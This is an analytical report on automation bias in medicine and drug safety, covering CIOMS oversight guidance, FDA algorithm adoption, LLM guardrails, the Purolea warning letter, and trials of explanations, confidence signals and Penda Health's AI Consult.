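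The reviewer has a quota of 60 reports in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes for each. Comparing every field with the pharmacist's letter would take 12 minutes. The reviewer checks only the fields, which agree with one another because the same software filled them all in, and accepts the report into the slower queue. On day 40, 25 days after the urgent deadline, a physician opens the letter and notices that the patient spent a night on the ward.

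This is an omission error, because the company failed to act after a falsely reassuring output. It's less clear that the reviewer was biased. The reviewer may have over-relied on the software by assuming it was right, or may have had doubts but no time to read the letter, like the clinician with 40 outputs and 60 minutes.

If the software wrongly marks a mild rash as serious, someone will probably notice, because the report goes quickly to people who will examine it closely. Fewer people look at a report wrongly marked "non-serious", so that mistake is harder to catch.

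Such errors are also rare among the reports marked non-serious. If 300 of 1,000 reports are serious and the software recognises 95% of them without raising any false alarms, it marks 715 reports non-serious, 15 of them wrongly. A reviewer would have to read about 48 of those 715 reports, on average, to find one error, which would take about nine and a half hours at 12 minutes each. The low-prevalence effect suggests that even a reviewer with enough time would miss some errors.

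CIOMS uses a similar failure as an example. If an algorithm misses serious cases, a company could have people review every report marked non-serious until it understands the fault. This review is sensible, but it can start only after someone discovers the fault, and in the example the discovery depended on a physician who happened to read the original letter.

### What CIOMS recommends

CIOMS Working Group XIV, which brought together regulators, companies and academics, wrote the report that CIOMS published in December 2025. The group chose broad principles over detailed instructions because it expected the technology to change quickly. It warns of automation bias, especially towards a system that did well in validation tests, and wants safety staff to feel able to challenge the software's output.

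Its main answer is human oversight in proportion to risk, which depends on how much the AI's output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Missing one duplicate in a huge database will rarely hurt anyone. Detecting a very serious side effect late would be rare, but it could be a disaster if millions of people take the drug.

CIOMS describes different degrees of human control. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. A human *on* the loop helps design the system and monitors how it performs, perhaps by checking samples. Removing names from reports may need little human involvement, but judging whether a drug caused a reaction usually needs a person, because the relevant facts may not be in the report. If a company wants no human in or on the loop, it should justify that with a risk assessment.

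This is a better use of people's time than checking everything equally. The difficulty is with a related suggestion, that a company might begin with a high proportion of human review and reduce it as confidence in the system grows. Suppose an AI is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, so they correct 2% of outputs. If they become less careful and catch only a quarter, they correct 1%, and the AI appears to have improved. A company that watches only the correction rate might then cut back its checks just as its reviewers were missing more errors. CIOMS calls for measures and thresholds that a company sets in advance, but these help only if they include an independent test of the reviewers, such as planting errors for them to find or having a second team reread a sample from scratch.

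#### Dismissing an output because it is unexpected

CIOMS also warns of the opposite danger, that staff who expect a certain answer may reject an AI output that is surprising but correct. This matters particularly in pharmacovigilance, whose purpose is to find unexpected side effects. A reviewer who has read hundreds of reports of dizziness with a blood-pressure drug may dismiss the first report that the software links to liver damage.

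A few reports can be enough to establish that a drug is dangerous. Robert Ball of the FDA and his co-authors give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. Experts attributed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection, to natalizumab after only a few cases, because the infection is so rare and the drug could plausibly suppress the immune system. If reviewers had dismissed two or three of those cases, patients could have waited much longer for a warning.

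CIOMS therefore asks staff to be both suspicious of AI and open to it. This correctly describes appropriate reliance, but it doesn't tell a reviewer which attitude is right for a given output. The reviewer can only tell by checking other evidence, such as the original letter, the patient's history or a call to the doctor who sent the report.

#### Smaller teams with less experience

CIOMS expects AI to reduce the need for large numbers of safety specialists. Some jobs may disappear, leaving a workforce that is smaller, less diverse and less experienced. The report compares this with what happens when organisations move work offshore. It also describes benefits for staff, who would escape repetitive tasks, spend more time on difficult scientific questions, and take on new jobs testing and supervising AI. They would need training in data science and in the weaknesses of each system.

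A smaller team can't review everything. Twenty people who each handle 60 reports a day process 1,200. If the company keeps only five of them, each has 240 reports a day, or two minutes per report over eight hours. The company must then check only a sample of the outputs, so it depends heavily on having judged the risks correctly.

The loss of experience may matter more. People probably learn to recognise an odd report by reading thousands of ordinary ones, so if software handles the ordinary ones, new staff may never acquire that skill. This is a conjecture about safety staff, and a good training programme might make up for some of the loss. But CIOMS expects the variable quality of safety reports to require more human involvement than AI needs in other fields, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking and less experienced workforce. On its project web page, *Working Group XIV*, CIOMS warns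 that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate the value that people add.

### Why FDA reviewers accepted one algorithm and rejected another

Drug safety staff don't accept every algorithm they are given. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FDA's safety reviewers responded to two kinds of AI that they had helped to develop. They welcomed the one that finds duplicate reports, but not the one that estimates how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction.

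Finding duplicate reports by hand is tedious, so software helps. In an example from CIOMS, a database holds a million reports, and 10% of them have a duplicate. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, and only one in 10 million is a duplicate. Even software that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a million would produce 500,000 false matches alongside 50,000 real ones. A person still has to check the matches, but can usually tell whether one is real by comparing the two reports.

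The FDA's duplicate finder compared many of the same details as the reviewers, and its developers showed the reviewers which details had produced each match. All the reviewers could try it in their own work for six months. Most of those who answered a survey said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output. Several called it a second check that did not replace their own search. If they keep doing their own search, they are protected against the omission error that the tool could cause, which is assuming it has found every duplicate.

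A judgment about whether a drug caused the harm is much harder to check. The reviewer has to weigh the timing, the patient's other illnesses and drugs, the natural course of the disease and what scientists know about how the drug works. The algorithm didn't use outside medical knowledge and relied on some features that reviewers don't use. Its developers proposed using it to decide which reports to read first, with reviewers still assessing every report themselves. The developers rejected a simpler version that sorted reports by whether they had enough information to judge, partly because it might discard an important case.

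Ball and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of how innovations spread, which holds that people adopt a new tool more readily when it is useful, simple, easy to try and compatible with the way they already work. The effort of checking the tool's output explains much of the difference more directly. A reviewer can confirm a duplicate much faster than they can find one, but to confirm a judgement about cause they have to make the whole judgement again. Mistakes about duplicates also had smaller consequences.

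The reviewers may have been wrong to reject the causality algorithm, because experts also disagree with one another. When three experts judged whether the drug was at least a possible cause in each report, all three agreed on only 61% of reports. When they split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so two experts picked at random would agree on about 61% + 39% ÷ 3, or 74%, of reports. An algorithm that matched an expert 74% of the time would therefore disagree with that expert no more often than a colleague would, although reviewers might well consider it unreliable.

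Automation bias is also hard to measure here, because the experts couldn't agree on the right answer for two in five reports. An experimenter could use only the reports on which everyone agreed, but those are probably the easy ones, where people are least likely to need the AI or be misled by it.

### Guardrails for an LLM that translates reports

Automatic checks on a model's input or output, called guardrails, can stop some errors before they reach a reviewer. Hakim and colleagues, most of whom worked at GSK, tested three guardrails on a language model they had trained to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives. They later published the work in a journal as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (2025).

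The model was small by current standards and made frequent mistakes. In the 2024 version of the study, safety experts graded its translations of 210 reports. They found mistakes in drug names in 59% of the translations, in side effects in 66% and in dates or times in 60%. They judged that 12.6% contained errors significant enough to affect how a reader interpreted the case. Today's LLMs translate far better, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates, but the guardrails address problems that better models also have.

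The most successful guardrail used dictionaries of drug names and medical terms. It compared the names in the Japanese original with those in the English text and raised an alarm if a name appeared in only one of them. In 20 random cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented, but the sample was too small to prove much. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, a guardrail that misses 14% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

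The dictionary check also had limitations. It couldn't recognise a misspelt drug name, and it raised no alarm if the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same text. For side effects, it often flagged mismatches in human translations too, perhaps because people describe symptoms in many different everyday words. Reviewers would learn to ignore the check if it often raised false alarms.

Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired or begin to trust the model. It can also act before anyone reads the text. Hakim's group point out that a reviewer who corrects an invented fact may later remember it as true, so it is better if the reviewer never sees it.

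Another guardrail screened out documents that weren't case reports by scoring how much each document differed from the reports in the training data. For a randomly chosen pair of one genuine report and one irrelevant document, the irrelevant document gets the higher score about 80% of the time. The score could help staff decide what to look at, but it isn't accurate enough to discard documents automatically, since a genuine report of an unusual reaction might also score high.

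The last guardrail could make automation bias worse. It highlighted words the model was uncertain about, to show reviewers where to look. But the translations that experts considered clinically accurate had higher average uncertainty than the inaccurate ones, so the model seems to have been more confident when it was wrong. A reviewer who focused on the highlighted words and trusted the rest could spend time on good text and miss confident mistakes. The comparison used averages for whole reports, so the highlights might still pick out the worst words within a report, but the group showed this with only one example.

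*Confident but unsupported*, which examines how LLMs assess liver injury from drugs, describes a subtler failure in which a model treats a lack of retrieved evidence as reassuring. A dictionary can't catch this error in reasoning, because every drug name in the answer could be correct. This supports the view in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, that narrow tasks with a clear reference standard may be more practical for LLMs than making drug safety judgements on their own.

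### Purolea and the missing process validation

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, is an unusually explicit example of reliance on AI in manufacturing. It made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), describes what investigators found there over three days in October 2025.

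Purolea told FDA investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. The FDA cited the company for failing to check that these documents were accurate and met manufacturing rules.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent's output never included it.

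If that account is true, this was an omission error. Purolea skipped validation because the AI didn't prompt the company to do it, not because the AI advised against it. The company could have found the requirement in the FDA's published regulations. Accepting a faulty procedure written by the AI would be a commission error. Purolea may have made some of those too, but the letter doesn't identify a specific mistake in any of the documents.

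However, the AI may not have made much difference. Nobody knows whether Purolea would have validated its processes without it. A company that doesn't know the rules can miss a requirement without using AI, just as many students in Lyell's study missed dangerous drugs when they had no software. Purolea also had an obvious reason to blame the software when investigators asked why it had broken the law.

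Purolea's other violations suggest a more general lack of knowledge or care. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes, accepted its suppliers' test results without establishing that they were reliable, and failed to review batch records before release. The FDA did not attribute any of these failures to AI.

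Eglovitch (2026) interviewed the lawyer Kalie Richardson for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson took the letter to mean that the FDA objects to unreviewed AI-generated documents rather than to the use of AI. She thought nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong.

The case is therefore weak evidence about the drug industry. Large manufacturers employ trained quality staff who would be very unlikely to overlook process validation and would probably miss subtler things. For example, an LLM drafting an investigation into a contaminated batch might list three plausible causes but omit the real one, and an experienced reviewer might check those three without thinking of a fourth. This is an inference from clinical experiments, and the Purolea case is not evidence for or against it.

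Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again, the FDA requires an authorised person in its quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces for manufacturing. This review could catch a wrong temperature or a missing signature in a procedure. The reviewer would have to know the regulations, or compare the documents with them line by line, to notice that a whole requirement is missing. The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant. The EU has drafted rules on AI in manufacturing.

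## Which changes to software and workflow reduce over-reliance?

Requiring a person to review AI output, as the FDA now does at Purolea, achieves little if the reviewer accepts all of it. Designers can change what the reviewer sees, when they see it, or which cases reach them. A useful change leads reviewers to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more good advice.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI helped the clinician correct 90 errors but led them to abandon 12 correct judgements. If a warning prevented six of those 12 mistakes but also made the clinician ignore the AI in nine of the 90 cases where it helped, patients would be slightly worse off.

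### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

Explanations are meant to show clinicians why a model reached its conclusion, so that they notice bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

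| AI predictions | Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a recovery of up to seven points, but even that would have left the clinicians performing worse than without AI.

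University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlighted patch of X-ray shows only where the model found something, so the clinician still has to work out what it found and whether that matters to the diagnosis.

LLMs can produce written explanations, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was correct.

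| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. With that format, radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, much the same as with hardly any explanation (last column). This doesn't support the conclusion by Spitzer's group that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to spot the model's errors. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis at least as often when its reasoning was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), so they don't seem to have judged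 the advice by its reasoning.

Much of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. But a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the format itself helped.

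The ranked list looks like the worst choice, because radiologists gave its wrong first answer in up to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options creates an illusion of completeness and discourages people from considering others. However, the formats were wrong on partly different cases, and radiologists who reached the same wrong diagnosis independently also counted as following the advice.

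The step-by-step explanations also added roughly half a minute of reading per case, because they averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis.

### Explanations that make errors cheap to check

An explanation is useful if it makes a check easier or more likely to find an error, but not if it merely sounds convincing. If an LLM advises against a drug because of "poor kidney function", the doctor still has to find the blood test. A link to the dated result would let the doctor check the claim in seconds. If links like this cut the effort of a check from 3 units to 1, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 1.25% instead of 3.75%, according to the cost-of-checking inequality.

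*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did not find this, but a more direct test did. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had members of the public solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, but made little difference when the maze was easy. A marked route through a maze is unusually easy to check, whereas a doctor who opens the right blood test may still misinterpret it.

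Links to the evidence also do little about omissions. In the example of the woman who fainted and "spent the night on a ward", software that missed that phrase and marked the reaction as non-serious would have nothing to link to. A better design for drug safety staff might show the pharmacist's letter beside the form and highlight every sentence that the software had *not* used, so that the overnight stay would stand out. This is an inference from the effort that checking takes, and the design would work only if most letters contained few unused sentences.

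### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on the AI's answer, and any disagreement is obvious. In the alien-prescribing experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure who answered first over-relied on the AI less than those who saw its advice from the start, but they took 14 seconds longer per case, which would add about nine minutes over 40 cases.

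Asking clinicians for a provisional answer before they see the AI's may reduce over-reliance partly by making them more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

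In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed written cases about equally well whether they saw an LLM's analysis before or after giving their own. They scored about 85% when they saw the LLM's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The model was more accurate than the physicians, so a workflow that encouraged them to defer to it was unlikely to do much harm. With a less accurate model, physicians might well do better giving their own analysis first.

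Having people answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't teach them to tell good advice from bad. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so no patient's care depended on the LLM.

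The LLM suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have taken it further away.

| Effect of the suggested change | Suggested per patient | Adopted per patient | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
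| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers adopted helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate. They ignored about two-thirds of all suggestions, so they were hardly deferential, but they reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of encounters. Reporting an error required extra paperwork, which may partly explain the low figure. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. No group saw the LLM's advice first, so the study can't show whether seeing it first would have been worse.

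Advice can also arrive after a clinician has stopped considering alternatives. Spitzer's group cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

A compromise is to ask for a brief commitment, such as the most likely diagnosis or a provisional score, rather than a complete plan. This would suit tasks like scoring a biopsy, where pathologists can enter their own score with one click after studying the slide. It would also give a drug company a record of pathologists' own scores, which the AIM-MASH validation study lacked.

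### Steps that force people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online, who had to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked for it.

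These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so the designs may be least helpful to the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking.

Clinicians would meet such a step thousands of times and might learn to click through it. A forced delay could even reduce checking. Unless they used each wait to look at the patient's data, the clinician with 40 outputs and 60 minutes would spend 20 minutes on 30-second waits and have time for only 13 full checks instead of 20. It makes more sense to require the extra step only for decisions where an error would be especially likely or dangerous.

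### Confidence signals

If software distinguished reliable outputs from doubtful ones, people would know where to focus their effort. Clinicians seem to want this information. In the small study of explanations by Wysocki and colleagues, 22 of 23 health professionals wanted to know how uncertain the model's recommendation was, and 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to it.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in the follow-up to their trial of planted LLM errors. They asked 72 physicians, all with at least ten hours of training in LLMs, to diagnose six written cases, and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

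Physicians in the treatment group saw two additional cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was the average of three LLMs' ratings of that recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%.

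Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning of physicians in the treatment group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the best evidence that a design change can help physicians who use LLMs, although the true effect could be small.

The trial can't show which cue helped. The benchmark figure may have contributed little, because any figure above 50% overstated how reliable the advice was in this trial. A hospital would face a similar problem if its patients were harder to diagnose than those in the test questions.

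#### When the rating models make the same mistake

The trial protocol lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. It could perhaps recognise the errors in the trial because the researchers had planted them. In ordinary use the errors would be its own, and it would probably approve many of them.

The adviser's rating can change the colour of the light. If the benchmark accuracy is 80% and the other two models each rate a recommendation at 70%, their average gives a red light. Adding a 100% rating from the adviser raises the average to 80%, and the light turns orange.

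The other models may also share the mistake, because they learned from much of the same text. Suppose an LLM gives 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If three independent raters each gave full marks to a wrong recommendation 20% of the time, about one of the 100 would get a green light. If one of the raters is the same LLM and always approves its own answers, four would. If the other two raters also make half of their mistakes on the same recommendations, ten would.

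The signal could still be useful. Suppose 540 of the 900 correct recommendations also get a green light. Ten of the 550 green recommendations (1.8%) are then wrong, compared with 90 of the other 450 (20%). A physician who checks only those 450 and catches 80% of their errors will find 72. Checking 450 at random would find 36, and checking all 1,000 would find 80. But the physician has good reason not to check green recommendations, so the ten wrong ones are likely to reach patients. The trial's designers kept a standard warning on green recommendations to guard against this.

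#### What the 7.6 points measure

The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't isolate acceptance of wrong advice. If the signal helped only with the three faulty recommendations, it raised scores on those by about 15 points. But some of the gain could have come from the other three cases, if a green or orange light persuaded physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. A red light is also, in effect, a second opinion from other models. Physicians could therefore have scored higher because they had a more accurate source, while deferring as much as before.

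For a hospital, the net effect matters more than the mechanism, and an average over right and wrong advice measures it better than a count of rejected errors. However, the benefit would be much smaller with a more reliable system. If the whole gain came from cases with faulty recommendations, it would be less than one point at an error rate of 5%.

### Letting software decide the clear cases

Another approach is to have the AI decide the cases it handles well and give the rest to a person. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023), learns how to divide the cases from past ones. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case to find the range of scores in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. New cases with scores in that range go to a clinician,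 and the AI decides the others.

The researchers tested CoDoC on records from British breast screening, where two readers normally assess each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. They calculated that it would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems they tested. These simulations used old cases, so they can't show how clinicians would behave if told the software had sent them only the difficult ones.

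This arrangement removes automation bias from the cases that clinicians decide, provided they don't see the AI's score. In the remaining cases, the hospital relies completely on the AI. Suppose an AI acting alone would make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, 40 of them among 300 uncertain ones. If clinicians make only 24 errors in those 300, the total falls from 50 to 34. But nobody checks the other 700 cases, so their ten errors remain. The total could also rise unnoticed if the hospital began to see different patients or changed its scanner.

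Such a system works only if the AI's score is a good guide to when the AI errs. It would not work with the translation model that Hakim's group tested, for example, because that model's confidence was not a good guide to its errors.

### Alerts only when something looks wrong

With AI Consult, the clinician does the work and the software checks it for mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed the tool for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and treat patients without a doctor present. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a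 specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

The tool described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to review the notes in the background whenever the clinician finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means the model has found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

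This design should limit over-reliance, because the clinician has to form a plan before the AI can criticise it. It should also produce fewer messages than a tool that comments on every decision. A green tick can still mislead a clinician who takes it as proof that the plan is right.

#### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which visits involved AI reviewed a sample of the notes. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

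At first, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. In both the AI group and the control group, which never saw the alerts, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching its staff, the figure fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients' deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. In one case, clinicians had ignored several red alerts.

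Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the diagnosis ended with a green tick, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the treatment did. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these were matters of opinion. The study also couldn't show whether a green tick made clinicians less careful. Penda could test this by hiding the tick in a random share of visits, but that might bring back the problem it added the tick to solve, which was that clinicians waited to see whether an alert would appear.

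The LLM may also have improved the notes more than the care. In the Nigerian study, academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 patients and found errors in significantly fewer plans after health workers revised them with the LLM. The physicians who examined the same patients saw no significant improvement. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the academics may simply have known more about long-term risks. But a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to notice or write down, and the Penda reviewers had the same limitation.

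#### The randomised trial

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

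After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. WEMU reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment matters because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. One had 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

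Expert reviewers again judged that the AI group had better diagnoses and treatment plans. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and running the model cost about four cents per patient. In the 2025 study, Sofi gives median times of 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. Coaching may explain some of the difference between the studies, because Penda was then pressing clinicians to deal with alerts during the visit, while the trial added no incentives or enforcement.

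In the trial's review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians seem to have rejected too much good advice. Experts rated 918 alerts as safe and appropriate and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved alerts they had rated safe and appropriate. For a tool with this record, getting clinicians to act on alerts would help more than making them more sceptical.

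The same design could work in drug safety, although no experiment described here has tried it there. An assessor would decide whether a reaction was serious, and the software would raise an alert only if its own classification differed. A correct alert could catch an overnight hospital stay that the assessor had missed. The assessor would still have to read every report, so the company would lose most of the time automation was supposed to save.

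### How the remedies compare

The effects in this table come from very different tasks and measures, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Jabbour's group, 457 clinicians; Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists | No significant protection from biased advice; lists of diagnoses may increase over-reliance | Reading time |
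| Explanations that ease checking | Vasconcelos's group, mazes | Less over-reliance where checking becomes much easier | Does little to expose omissions |
| Own judgement first | Fogliato's group, 19 veterinary radiologists; Swaroop's group, puzzles | Less agreement with the AI, whether right or wrong | Extra time and rejected good advice |
| Forced reflection | Buçinca's group, 199 members of the public | Less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations | Delay and annoyance |
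| Confidence signals | Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher when half the advice was wrong | False reassurance when the models share an error |
| AI decides clear cases | CoDoC, simulation with past cases | 25% fewer false positives in breast screening, with no more missed cancers | Nobody checks the AI's confident errors |
| Alerts only for likely mistakes | Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors in notes; no significant change in treatment failure | Ignored alerts and misplaced trust in a green tick |

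## What can training, staffing and monitoring achieve?

A hospital or drug company that buys its software from a vendor often can't change how the software displays its advice. It can still train its staff, give them more time to check the advice, and measure how many of the software's errors they accept.

### Warnings and practice with real failures

Telling people that a machine can be wrong has had mixed results. In a flight-simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that people can doubt a wrong instruction when they see it, but nothing reminds them of the training when an alert is missing.

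Lyell and colleagues found that students mostly followed false alerts despite instructions to double-check, and concluded that efforts to make people verify alerts have had limited success. More encouragingly, a 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's errors in a simulated medical task, with no sign that they worked better against false alarms than against missed cases. The participants weren't medical experts, though, and may not have weighed the two kinds of error as a physician would.

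Experiencing an automated aid's failures during training seems to change people's behaviour more than a general warning does. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but still not all of it. People who checked less were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the experiment is better evidence that experiencing failures increases checking than that it prevents errors.

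A hospital could train radiologists on old scans, including some in which its own software missed a cancer, and reveal the right answer after each one. Radiologists would learn that the software can fail and where it tends to. But if the software is wrong in six of 20 practice cases and its real error rate is 2%, they may become too suspicious and start rejecting good advice. The trainer would have to tell them the real rate.

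### Courses on AI for doctors

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* is a 2026 study of 326 general practitioners and internists who took a course on using AI. Their median score rose from 62% to 85% for diagnosis, from 57% to 80% for treatment planning and from 50% to 67% for patient counselling.

The study compared the same doctors before and after the course, but they used AI in the later test, so some of the gain could have come from the AI's answers. Doctors without the course might have gained as much from the same tool. Higher scores also don't show that the doctors became better at rejecting wrong advice. In Qazi's first trial, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still scored lower when the LLM's recommendations contained deliberate errors.

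The doctors in the 2026 study also took longer per correct answer after the course, as one would expect if they had learned to check the AI. A course may therefore achieve little in a clinic where doctors have no time to check. A better test would randomise doctors to take the course now or later, give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice, and allow them only as much time as they have at work.

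### Making people answer for their accuracy

Accountability can reduce automation bias, at least in a laboratory. In another simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

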